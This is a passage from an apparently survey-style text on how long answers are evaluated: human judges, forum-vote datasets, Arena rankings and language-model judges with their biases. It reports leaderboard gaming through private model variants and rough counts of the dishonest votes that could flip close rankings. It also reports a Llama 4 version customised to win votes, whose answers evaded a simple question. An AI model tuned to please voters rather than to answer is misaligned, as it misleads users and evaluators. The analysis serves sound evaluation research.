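Another option is to hire better judges, which may not cost much more. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 for crowdworkers to rate 200 stories and $187.50 for three English teachers to do the same. But when two of the teachers re-rated the stories they had disagreed about most, one of them changed their own earlier rating in about 20% of cases. Some disagreement between judges therefore comes from individual judges being inconsistent, although the rate would probably be lower for stories that hadn't caused so much disagreement.

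A newer problem is that a crowdworker can ask a chatbot to do the task. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, including questions that required written answers. They suspected language model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific, another platform for online studies, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They relied on signs such as copying and pasting, and could not confirm who had used a model. Their definition of model use also covers people who wrote their own answer and had a chatbot polish it.

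These figures may not apply to pairwise comparisons, because clicking on an answer takes much less effort than writing one. But comparing two long answers carefully does take effort, which a worker can avoid by pasting both into a chatbot. Researchers would then be paying human rates for an automatic judge's verdict. Workers who use the same chatbot will also tend to agree, so an unusually high kappa could be a sign of chatbot use rather than reliable judgement.

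On Prolific, Xu and Malkin detected no use of language models after asking participants not to use them, although use there was already low. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, and data quality fell. They recommend recording keystrokes and including questions that need a written answer. In a pairwise study, researchers could ask for a short reason for each choice and check whether the judge typed or pasted it. Ordinary attention checks help little here because language models pass them easily.

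### Ratings and choices

In a pairwise choice, unlike a single rating, the judge sees two answers together and has to say which is better. Karpinska and colleagues tested the effect of seeing both. Some crowdworkers rated either human stories or stories by GPT-2, an early language model. Others rated a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side. Teachers rated the two kinds of story a week apart.

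| Judges and format | Source of story | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers, separately | Human | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Crowdworkers, separately | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowdworkers, side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Crowdworkers, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, separately | Human | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
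| Teachers, separately | GPT-2 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Crowdworkers who saw only GPT-2 stories rated them about as highly as other crowdworkers rated human-written stories, and on some days higher for likability. Those who saw both kinds together clearly preferred the human-written stories. The difference came mainly from lower ratings for the GPT-2 stories, whose relevance score fell from 3.44 to 2.70.

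The side-by-side format seems to have made the crowdworkers more accurate. A contrast effect might have exaggerated the gap, since a mediocre story looks worse beside a good one, but the teachers gave GPT-2 an even lower relevance score, 2.54, without seeing the stories together. The teachers didn't need the side-by-side format because each rated all 400 stories, and they said it took 10 to 20 to settle on a standard. Most crowdworkers rated only one or two.

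*RankME* (2018) found the best agreement when judges saw several texts at once and rated each on an absolute scale. Hosking and colleagues cite this result as their reason for using side-by-side ratings in their own experiments. The result supports showing answers together, but it doesn't show that choosing between them is better than rating them, because all the judges gave ratings.

Fan and colleagues used both ratings and choices in the 2019 ELI5 study, but the two formats can't be fairly compared from its results because the ratings covered only fluency, while the choice also involved accuracy. A fair test would ask about overall quality in both formats, with the same answers and judges from the same pool.

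Even consistent judges can rank systems differently when they choose between two answers than when they rate each one. Suppose system A's answers always deserve a 4, while system B's deserve a 5 on 60% of questions and a 1 on the other 40%. B wins 60% of comparisons, but its average rating is 3.4, compared with 4 for A. Pairwise choices record which answer is better but not by how much, so they favour a system that is usually slightly better and occasionally terrible. Most people would rather have system A for questions about medicine or law.

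Researchers can use both formats by asking judges to rate two answers side by side and then say which they prefer. The ratings would reveal occasional very bad answers, and the preference question would take little extra time because the judge has already read both answers.

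## Preferences drawn from public votes

Hired judges are slow and expensive, so researchers also use votes from public websites, which collect millions of them for free. On forums such as Reddit, readers vote on individual answers, and researchers convert the scores into preferences between pairs of answers. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users ask their own questions, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Voters in both cases get no instructions about what to consider.

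### Turning forum scores into pairs

In 2023, researchers at Stanford released the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which has 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments, including 21,676 from "Explain Like I'm Five". A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. If two people reply to the same post and the later reply has the higher score, the dataset counts the later reply as preferred.

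Earlier comments have more time to collect votes. Suppose 1,000 people see an early answer and 4% upvote it, while only 500 see a later answer and 6% upvote it. The early answer gets 40 upvotes and the later one 30, although readers liked the later one more. The dataset therefore includes only pairs in which the later comment has the higher score, because a head start can't explain that lead. ELI5 doesn't correct for timing, so some of its answers may have become reference answers partly because they were posted early.

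Under the timing rule, the preferred comment is always the later one, so anything typical of late comments will look like something readers want. For instance, late answers may be longer because they took more time to write, or they may correct an earlier reply. The rule also doesn't guarantee equal exposure, because a late comment that attracts a few quick votes can rise to the top of the page.

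Some of the preferences are very weak, because a comment needs a score of only 2 to qualify and a score of 3 against 2 is enough to make a pair. Many pairs also come from the same post, since a post with 50 comments could in principle supply 1,225. When the Stanford researchers trained a model to predict preferences about cooking answers, it did better on most pairs if they used only pairs in which one score was at least double the other, and no more than five pairs from each post.

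### What a forum score measures

Reddit displays scores publicly, and people are more likely to upvote a comment that already has a high score, so a comment's upvotes are not all independent opinions. The Stanford researchers also caution that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources.

To see whether hired judges agree with forum votes, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, gave annotators pairs of answers to questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites:

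| First answer | Second answer | Pairs | Annotators preferred the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-voted | Lowest-voted | 134 | 79.1% |
| Highest-voted | Answer to a related but different question | 422 | 73.9% |
| Highest-voted | Machine answer with planted falsehoods | 556 | 61.0% |
| ChatGPT's | Highest-voted | 556 | 57.2% |

In the first row, the annotators disagreed with the votes on about a fifth of the pairs, even though the votes strongly favoured one answer. Some of this disagreement must come from the annotators' errors rather than from errors in the votes, because in about a quarter of the pairs in the second row, the annotators preferred an answer to a different question. The experts in Xu and colleagues' study agreed with Reddit's votes less often, at 62.4%, but they weren't comparing the best answer with the worst.

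Votes on human answers are a poor guide to preferences between machine answers. Rosset and colleagues trained a small model on Stack Exchange votes alone and used it to predict the choices of WebGPT's judges. Its accuracy was 51.1%, close to chance, while always picking the longer answer was right 56.7% of the time. Adding training pairs that illustrated qualities such as relevance and thoroughness raised the model's accuracy to 58.1%. The votes probably worked poorly in part because forum users rarely post answers to the wrong question, so a model trained on votes alone can't learn to reject them.

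### LFQA-HP-1M

The largest collection of preferences about long answers, LFQA-HP-1M, relies mainly on forum scores. Jahan and colleagues describe it as 1.3 million human preference annotations covering 300,000 questions. Two of its three sources contain direct comparisons, with about 36,000 from Chatbot Arena and 17,000 from a collection that accompanied Xu and colleagues' 2023 study. Even if all of these survived filtering, at least 96% of the dataset would come from the third source, an expanded version of the Stanford data that includes Stack Exchange, where people may not have compared the two answers in a pair.

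To select long-form questions, the researchers first defined them as questions that express one clear need for information and call for several sentences of explanation. They excluded requests for personal advice, opinions, recommendations, creative writing and code. Five students labelled 100 questions, and the researchers used their feedback to refine the definition before a second round with another 100.

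A language model, Llama 4, then applied the definition to about 900,000 prompts. When tested on the second set of questions, it found only 59% of those the students considered long-form, but the students agreed with 92% of its selections. GPT-4o did slightly better but cost at least 50 times as much. To save more money, the researchers gave Llama 4 ten prompts at a time. They kept only the classifications to which it assigned a probability of essentially 100%.

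The researchers also tested the filter on 24,331 ELI5 questions. Llama 4 gave a certain classification for 20,048 and accepted 19,224, or 79% of the full set. The paper reports 95.9% accuracy, based only on the certain classifications. This figure assumes that every ELI5 question is long-form, so a filter that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

#### Which features predict the preferred answer

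Jahan and colleagues took a sample of about 5,000 pairs, of which 70% came from forum scores, and rated each answer on nine features with automatic tools. They then fitted a model in which the log-odds of preferring one answer are a weighted sum of the differences between the two answers' ratings:

| Feature | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
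| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

Coherence and completeness matter most. If two answers differ only by one point in coherence on a five-point scale, the more coherent one has a 64% chance of being preferred. If the factuality weight also applies to a five-point scale, an answer with the best factuality rating has only a 55% chance of being preferred to one with the worst. This may be because voters don't notice errors or because the automatic tool measures factuality badly.

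Relevance could get a negative weight even if people like relevant answers. A language model rated relevance, coherence and completeness, and an answer that does well on one will usually do well on the others. When features overlap this much, a regression can overestimate the weight of one and compensate with a negative weight for another. The researchers instead suggest that wordy answers earn high relevance ratings but lose votes.

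The feature model predicted 68.3% of preferences. Three language models that read the answers directly did about as well, with GPT-4o at 69.4%, Llama 4 Scout at 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 68.3%. Differences of a point could easily arise by chance in a test set of this size. All four may be close to the highest accuracy that noisy forum scores allow, since even models that the Stanford researchers trained specifically on such scores were right only about 73% of the time.

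#### Tests of language models as judges

Jahan and colleagues also looked for inconsistencies in the three language models, all now old. They first tested for circular preferences, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

Reversing the order of the answers changed each model's accuracy by two percentage points or less. This is weak evidence of consistency, because verdicts that change from right to wrong can cancel out those that change from wrong to right.

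GPT-4o disagreed with the human preference in 419 of about 1,400 test pairs. It chose the longer answer in 248 of those disagreements and the shorter one in 171, so overall it picked the longer answer about five percentage points more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 showed a similar preference for longer answers, while Llama 4's was small enough to be chance.

Finally, the researchers altered the answers without changing their meaning. Replacing words with synonyms reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6%, and adding small spelling errors reduced it by 10.7%. The second drop may not be a fault in the judge, since people might also think less of an answer with spelling errors.

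### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena started in 2023. Users can enter any prompt and declare a tie instead of choosing an answer. The site originally used Elo ratings but now fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. By February 2026, Arena had collected more than five million votes and published its ranking code.

To adjust for style, Arena adds a term to its statistical model of the votes for differences in features such as length and formatting. If users like bullet points, this term attributes some of a bullet-heavy model's wins to its style instead of its strength. Arena is also working on similar adjustments for sentiment. Like any adjustment for length, these adjustments can remove credit that a model deserves.

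In the 2019 ELI5 evaluation, Fan and colleagues used the same questions for every system, whereas Arena's users write their own, including requests for code and creative writing as well as explanations. These users also judge the answers. They know what they wanted to find out, which a hired judge can only guess, but those who ask because they don't know the answer will find it hard to spot mistakes. Because each question usually gets only one vote, researchers can't measure how often users agree.

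### The ranking in November 2026

These are some of the places in Arena's overall ranking for 16–22 November, as reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site:

| Place | Model | Company | Score | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
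| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |
| 30 | GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 1482 ± 5 | 34,708 |

The differences are small. A gap of 7 points between first and second place means users would choose the leader about 51% of the time, and detecting that preference reliably would take about 19,000 direct votes. The leader's expected win rate against the model in 30th place is only 56%, slightly less than the 57% preference between the two best models in the 2019 ELI5 study.

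The 30 models may still differ considerably in capability. Many everyday questions may be too easy to separate them, or the differences may be in accuracy, which users often can't check. The order also depends on the task. In Arena's ranking for web development, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 1824 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth with 1769. IT之家 notes that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and that scores from different rankings aren't comparable.

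### Testing many versions and publishing the best

The best-known criticism of Arena is that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million comparisons. They found that Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena.

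A company can gain from this practice through luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6.3 points on Arena's scale. If a company submits 50 identical models, the best score will on average be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Arena simulated this case and got 11 points.

Singh and colleagues simulated a much larger effect. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in the text of their paper, but about 100 points from only ten in a summary box. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, four times what luck would produce with 3,000 votes. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the researchers chose this spread themselves and that it mixes luck with real differences between versions. Arena sees no problem with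 the real differences, because it considers helping companies find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose.

The researchers also submitted the same model to the site twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Arena correctly points out that the confidence intervals of the identical models overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. But this also supports the criticism, because a company that can keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

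Arena is right that the benefit from luck is small and shrinks as new votes come in. If a model has 3,000 early votes that overstate its score by 11 points, its combined score is still about 7 points too high after 2,000 new votes, and about 1 point too high after 27,000. But small errors matter when scores are close, and in the November 2026 ranking, 10 points separated fourth place from tenth.

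The more serious problem is that the version with the most votes may not give the best answers. In April 2025, Arena acknowledged that Meta had customised the Llama 4 model in its ranking to appeal to human preferences, and that Meta should have made this clearer. *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the statement. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the version that Meta had released publicly. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, the customised model responded to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis, and avoided the question.

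Arena first replied to *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company could still use the scores to choose which model to release and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and allowing perhaps three private versions per company at a time. Arena said any company could test as many versions as Arena's system had room for. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

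Arena's policy (2026), updated in April, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the ranking. A company that gets a score for an unreleased model must also publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of receiving it. This second rule keeps models that nobody can use from staying in the ranking, but doesn't by itself reveal the scores of rejected versions.

### Unequal access to votes

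Companies also learn from the questions users ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena. Arena objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from the definition of "open", because the lower figure covers only models whose developers release everything. Adding models with downloadable weights brings the paper's own estimate to 38.6%.

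The researchers trained models on different amounts of Arena data to test whether it helps. When its share of the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an automatic judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much in real votes. Training on Arena's questions still helped with similar ones, but the benefit on other tasks was limited, which suggests that the models had mostly adapted to the test.

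### How few votes can change a ranking

A few votes can change the order of models with close scores. Gemini 4 Carbon led the November ranking by 7 points after 4,262 votes. Assuming it won about half of its comparisons, it would have lost that lead if about 40 users had voted the other way.

Dishonest votes could have the same effect. About 120 extra wins would have raised Claude Fable 5.2 by 8 points, moving it from seventh place to a tie for fourth. Hiding the models' names makes this harder, but a voter might still recognise a model by its style or by how it answers a particular question. The voter would also have to wait for the model to appear. If it took part in 5% of comparisons, collecting 120 votes would take about 2,400 attempts. A program could do this far more easily than a person, so the site also has to detect automated voting. Manipulation is easiest soon after a model's release,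 when it has few votes and public interest is greatest.

A ranking based on every vote would also include careless votes from people who hardly looked at the outputs. *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, a study by researchers including Arena staff, used the site's votes on web applications but kept only those from users who had spent between one and ten minutes trying the applications. It also excluded ties and pairs of nearly identical outputs.

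Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. By the company's standards, the votes would be no better than coin tosses, which is hard to believe of a representative sample. The figure may depend on how the company chose the votes or treated ties, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are inferior to paid judgements. Still, one of its examples is a fair warning about such votes, because the winning answer in a comparison about *The Wizard of Oz* contained an invented quotation.

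### Choosing between votes and a hired panel

Public votes are the better evidence of what people choose when they ask their own questions. They cover topics researchers wouldn't have thought to include, and new questions arrive daily, so a model can't simply memorise the test. They can also measure small preferences that few studies could afford to detect. Gemini 4 Argon's 27,193 votes give an interval of ±5 rating points, or about 0.7 percentage points in win rate. A hired panel would need nearly 20,000 independent judgements to match that precision.

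Researchers can learn why people chose an answer only from a panel of judges. The panel's organisers can give every system the same questions, have several people judge each pair of answers, ask about accuracy separately and require judges to check sources. They can also put a deliberate error in an answer and see which judges notice it. More public votes can't replace these controls, because they don't correct mistakes that most users share.

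SciArena, the source of most of Hou and colleagues' data on citations, has researchers vote on answers to scientific questions much as the public votes on Arena. Experts with access to sources could also judge a random sample of questions and answers from a public site. If they choose the same models as the public, the public votes are probably good enough for that kind of question. If they don't, their reasons will show what the public missed or what the experts undervalue.

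## Automatic judges measured against human choices

Researchers who can't afford a panel of human judges often use a program to choose between answers. The program may be a word-overlap metric such as ROUGE, a reward model, or a language model given instructions like those for a human judge. To test the program, researchers run it on pairs of answers that people have already judged and count how often the choices match. Even good language models typically match only 60–75% of human choices between long answers.

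### Reading an accuracy figure

Suppose a test has 100 pairs, each with one human and one machine answer, and people preferred the human answer in 80 of them. A metric then makes its own choices:

| | Matches when people chose the human answer (80 pairs) | Matches when people chose the machine answer (20 pairs) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metric | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Always pick the human answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |

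The metric's 75% accuracy is above the 50% expected by chance but below the 80% achieved by a rule that ignores the content of the answers. On the 20 pairs where that rule fails, the metric was right less than half the time.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how well an open model could detect made-up statements. The model gave the same verdict on every item, and because that verdict was correct for 58.1% of them, its accuracy was significantly better than chance.

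Human disagreement also limits the accuracy a judge can reach. Suppose two people agree on 73% of pairs. If the majority is the same size on every pair, it must be about 84% of people (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73), and a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match 84% of individual votes. If people are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two people still agree 73% of the time, but no judge can expect to match more than 73% of votes. The maximum accuracy is therefore between 73% and 84%.

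An automatic judge's agreement with people is higher if the standard is a majority verdict, which is less noisy than a single vote. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a language model matched the majority's choice between arguments 72.0% of the time, while pairs of people agreed only 56.0% of the time. A person would also match the majority more often than they match one other individual, so these figures alone don't show that the model was better than a person. In the paper's fairer comparison, which left out one person at a time, the model agreed with the remaining people at least as well as the excluded person did in 84.1% of cases.

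### The metrics of 2023

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* tested 12 metrics on 3,478 overall preferences from three groups of judges. BERTScore, like ROUGE, compares an answer with a reference, but it matches meanings instead of exact words. RankGen scores how well an answer fits the question. QAFactEval checks an answer against source documents. The researchers also trained two language models, Longformer and a version of GPT-3, on WebGPT's comparisons. The table shows how often some of these metrics, and two simple rules, matched people's choices:

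| | Experts | WebGPT's judges, person and model | WebGPT's judges, two models | 2021 volunteers, person and model | 2021 volunteers, two models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always pick the human answer | – | 61% | – | 81% | – |
| Pick the longer answer | 68% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 48% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 53% | 53% | 43% | 52% |
| BERTScore | 57% | 57% | 51% | 46% | 61% |
| RankGen | 60% | 58% | 52% | 63% | 54% |
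| QAFactEval | – | 50% | 54% | – | – |
| Longformer | 67% | 62% | 59% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-3 | 69% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 51% |

None of the metrics reliably matched human choices. The trained ones reached 60–69% at their best, while the experts agreed with each other 80% of the time and WebGPT's judges 73%. The best result, GPT-3's 69% on the 129 expert pairs, was only one match more than always picking the longer answer achieved.

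When the volunteers compared a person's answer with a model's, always picking the person's answer would have matched 81% of their choices, and no metric came close. One metric, which gives higher scores to text that is more predictable to the older model GPT-2, matched only 28%. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing, so this metric mostly favoured the models' answers, which the volunteers usually rejected.

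### Why factual support was easier to measure

QAFactEval did much better at predicting judgements of factual accuracy alone. WebGPT's judges had also said which answer was more factually accurate in 149 pairs, and the metric matched 69% of those choices. Always picking the human answer would have matched 52%, and always picking the longer one 57%. No metric matched more than 62% of the overall preferences from the same project.

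This is probably because the metric and the judges assessed almost the same thing. QAFactEval generates questions and answers from a text and checks whether the source documents give the same answers. WebGPT's judges also assessed accuracy by looking for support in the documents. Overall preference also depends on clarity, completeness and relevance, and each judge decides how much these matter, so even a perfect measure of support would fail to predict many choices.

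The evidence is promising but limited. With 149 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for QAFactEval is about 61–76%, which includes the 65% scored by a version of Longformer given the documents. The metric also needs documents to work, and it would not penalize a false claim that appeared in them.

### LFQA-E

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) criticised the 2023 expert data for being small, entirely in English and without a tie option. They objected mainly that the data had no authoritative reference answers, so people and metrics had no fixed standard for what an answer should contain.

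The researchers' own test has 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons on 15 topics. The 1,193 Chinese comparisons come from university-entrance practice papers and postgraduate entrance exams, with reference answers by teachers and professors. The researchers used files that nobody had put online, so that models were unlikely to have seen them. The 6,130 English comparisons use recent ELI5 questions. The reference answers for these are still top-ranked Reddit answers, but two annotators had to approve each one.

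Annotators listed the key points in the reference, checked which of them each answer contained, and then chose the better answer or called a tie. Two people judged each pair, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.65. To make the choices difficult, the researchers paired human answers that had similar votes or marks, and paired machine answers from models of similar ability.

This gives judges a clearer task than asking which answer they prefer, but like ROUGE, it penalises good answers that make different points from the reference. GPT-4o also cleaned up and paraphrased the human answers, so the test may not show how judges assess ordinary human writing.

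The researchers tested 17 methods, including ROUGE, reward models, general language models and models trained specifically to evaluate text. The accuracies below are averages over the two languages:

| Judge | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People with doctorates | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| ROUGE | 52.6% |
| Pick the longer answer | 47.7% |

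Part of the gap between models and people comes from ties. When annotators called a tie, the best model agreed only 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese. For example, if a fifth of all pairs are ties, a judge that is right on 9% of the ties and 70% of the pairs with a winner has an overall accuracy of 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 70% ≈ 58%.

A judge's measured accuracy can depend as much on technical settings as on its judgement. When the researchers removed the randomness from the models' output, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the English pairs fell from 59.6% to 2.7%. Random guessing among three options would get about a third right, so the model was probably failing to give usable verdicts.

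Fan, Ling and colleagues conclude that their test is harder than the 2023 data, on which GPT-4o scored 70.0%, Qwen2.5-32B 74.2% and GPT-5 68.9%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the older data had no ties. Still, those models did little better than picking the longer answer, which had already scored 68% on pairs from the 2023 study.

### Newer language models as judges

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which strong models judging general chat agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Long, specialised answers have proved much harder to judge.

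*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges on 2,000 votes from its site, where researchers choose between two answers to a scientific question. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1% of the votes, and GPT-5 matched 63.2%. Experts with similar backgrounds agreed with each other 82% of the time, and people who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time. By the earlier reasoning, 82% agreement means that an ideal judge would match 82–90% of the votes. Noise in the votes therefore accounts for roughly 10 to 18 of the 35 percentage points that o3 missed.

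Other tests found similar rates of agreement. In the test by Jahan and colleagues, which relied mainly on forum scores, GPT-4o matched 69.4% of choices. The automatic judge in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* matched experts' choices between research reports 52–65% of the time.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, used much longer texts, averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys, stories and medical reviews. They tried eight model configurations with four kinds of instructions. Accuracy averaged 56.4%, and the best combination reached 67.4%. The researchers counted practical failures, such as prompts too long for the model or refusals to judge legal topics, as wrong verdicts, so these account for some of the errors.

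In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but had only a few sentences on the uncertainty, which was the point of the question. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Qwen3-Max seems to have rewarded the amount of material.

Model judges agree more closely with people when an answer can be checked. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) compared model and human scores for answers about code. The correlation was 0.92 even for answers over 300 words, and length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between model and human scores. But a high correlation is easier to achieve when answers vary widely in quality, and it doesn't show that the models could choose between two similar answers.

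These studies did not test the strongest models available in late 2026, which may be better judges.

### Position and length

Many automatic judges change their verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped. In tests by Chen, Dong and colleagues, this happened in 10.6% of creative writing pairs with Kimi K2.6 and in 78.7% with GPT-4o-mini. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict in 50% of pairs. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict in 55.6% of comparisons between medical reviews.

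However, a consistent judge is not always accurate. Kimi K2.6 rarely changed its judgements of creative writing, but it matched human preferences only 55.9% of the time.

Position bias often favours the first answer, though its direction varies between models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, presented each pair of answers in both orders. When asked about overall quality, the judges picked whichever answer came first both times in 16.4% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 5.4%.

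Length bias also varies between judges. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers about 11 percentage points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less. Length seems to act as a tie-breaker. When people called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

Running each comparison in both orders removes the effect of position but not of length. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a majority vote over both orders left the judges' ranking performance at 0.61. Subtracting the part of the judges' scores predicted by answer length raised their performance to about 0.85.

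Biases matter more for automatic judges than random errors do, because a program can make thousands of comparisons cheaply. Suppose people prefer system A to system B 57% of the time, and an automatic judge matches their choices 65% of the time, with random errors. Its win rate for A will be

0.5 + (2 × 0.65 − 1) × 0.07 = 52.1%

Detecting this preference takes about 4,400 independent comparisons instead of 400, which is feasible. But if B always writes the longer answer, and the judge picks the longer answer 11 percentage points more often than people do, A's win rate falls to around 41%, however many comparisons the judge makes.

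### Giving the judge a reference or criteria

An automatic judge can be given a reference answer or a list of criteria to check answers against. In the long-text tests, average accuracy was 53.3% with neither, 58.7% with a reference and 57.9% with both. The reference helped most when the task was to decide whether a long solution ended in the right answer, because it supplied that answer. Accuracy on this task rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. Criteria raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8%, but lowered it for medical reviews and for the content of scientific surveys.

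*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found that lists of criteria could make judges less accurate when a model wrote them from the question alone, but consistently helped when refined by the paper's method.

Clearer criteria may also make automatic judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with humans. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used five language models as judges, found the criteria on which they disagreed most, and had one of the five rewrite those criteria. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that their verdict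 is correct.

### When the human choice is wrong

All these tests treat the human choice as the right answer. If people choose badly, a judge will score higher by making the same mistakes than by avoiding them.

Random human mistakes lower the measured accuracy of automatic judges but need not change their ranking. Suppose people pick the better answer 80% of the time, one automatic judge does so 90% of the time, and another does so 80% of the time. If all the errors are independent, the judges agree with people on 74% and 68% of pairs, respectively.

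Mistakes that a judge shares with people can reverse the order. Suppose people are right on 80 of 100 pairs and on the other 20 a confident tone misleads them. Judge X ignores tone, while judge Y has learned from human choices to like it:

| | Matches when people were right (80 pairs) | Matches when people were wrong (20 pairs) | Total matches | Better answer chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
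| Judge X | 72 | 2 | 74 | 90 |
| Judge Y | 76 | 16 | 92 | 80 |

Y would score 18 points higher than X on the usual test, although X chooses the better answer more often. Using Y as a reward model would be even worse, because it would train other models to sound confident.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had recent language models and two cheaper classifiers rate ELI5 answers on separate criteria, then compared the results with the average human rating. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was 68.1% accurate, and no judge was significantly more accurate than that.

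In a comparison of four automatic judges, average agreement on a chance-corrected scale was 0.70 between judges but 0.46 between judges and human ratings. The judges may make the same mistakes in assessing quality, but the human ratings were also noisy. Individual raters agreed with the average of the other raters at only 0.39, below the judges' 0.46.

Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at the most confident errors of one classifier, Jev, on seven datasets. The language models gave the same verdict as Jev 96% of the time, about twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed, so some of those "errors" may be reasonable verdicts. Disagreement can't explain the other ten, where the raters were unanimous, although unanimous raters can be wrong too.

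Researchers could settle such cases by giving the disputed pairs to experts who can consult sources, without revealing which verdict came from a person. In the example above, judge X disagrees with people on 26 pairs and is right on 18 of them, so the experts would mostly side with judge X. The experts should also check some pairs on which everyone agreed, because checking only the disputed pairs would miss shared mistakes.

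### Choosing a standard

Researchers can avoid this circularity by testing judges against something more reliable than preference. They can plant a factual error in a good answer and see whether the judge prefers the original, which requires no human votes. They can also have experts write separate criteria and check whether each answer meets them. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and models checked answers to professional questions against such criteria in 101 tasks. Two experts agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, and the better models agreed with experts at about 0.60. On this narrower task, a model can replace a second expert with little loss of agreement.

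Deciding whether an answer meets a criterion is easier than deciding which criteria make an answer good. Experts who write a list of criteria may not notice that they have left out what makes an explanation clear to a beginner. Fact-checking has a similar limit, because two accurate answers can differ greatly in how much they help.

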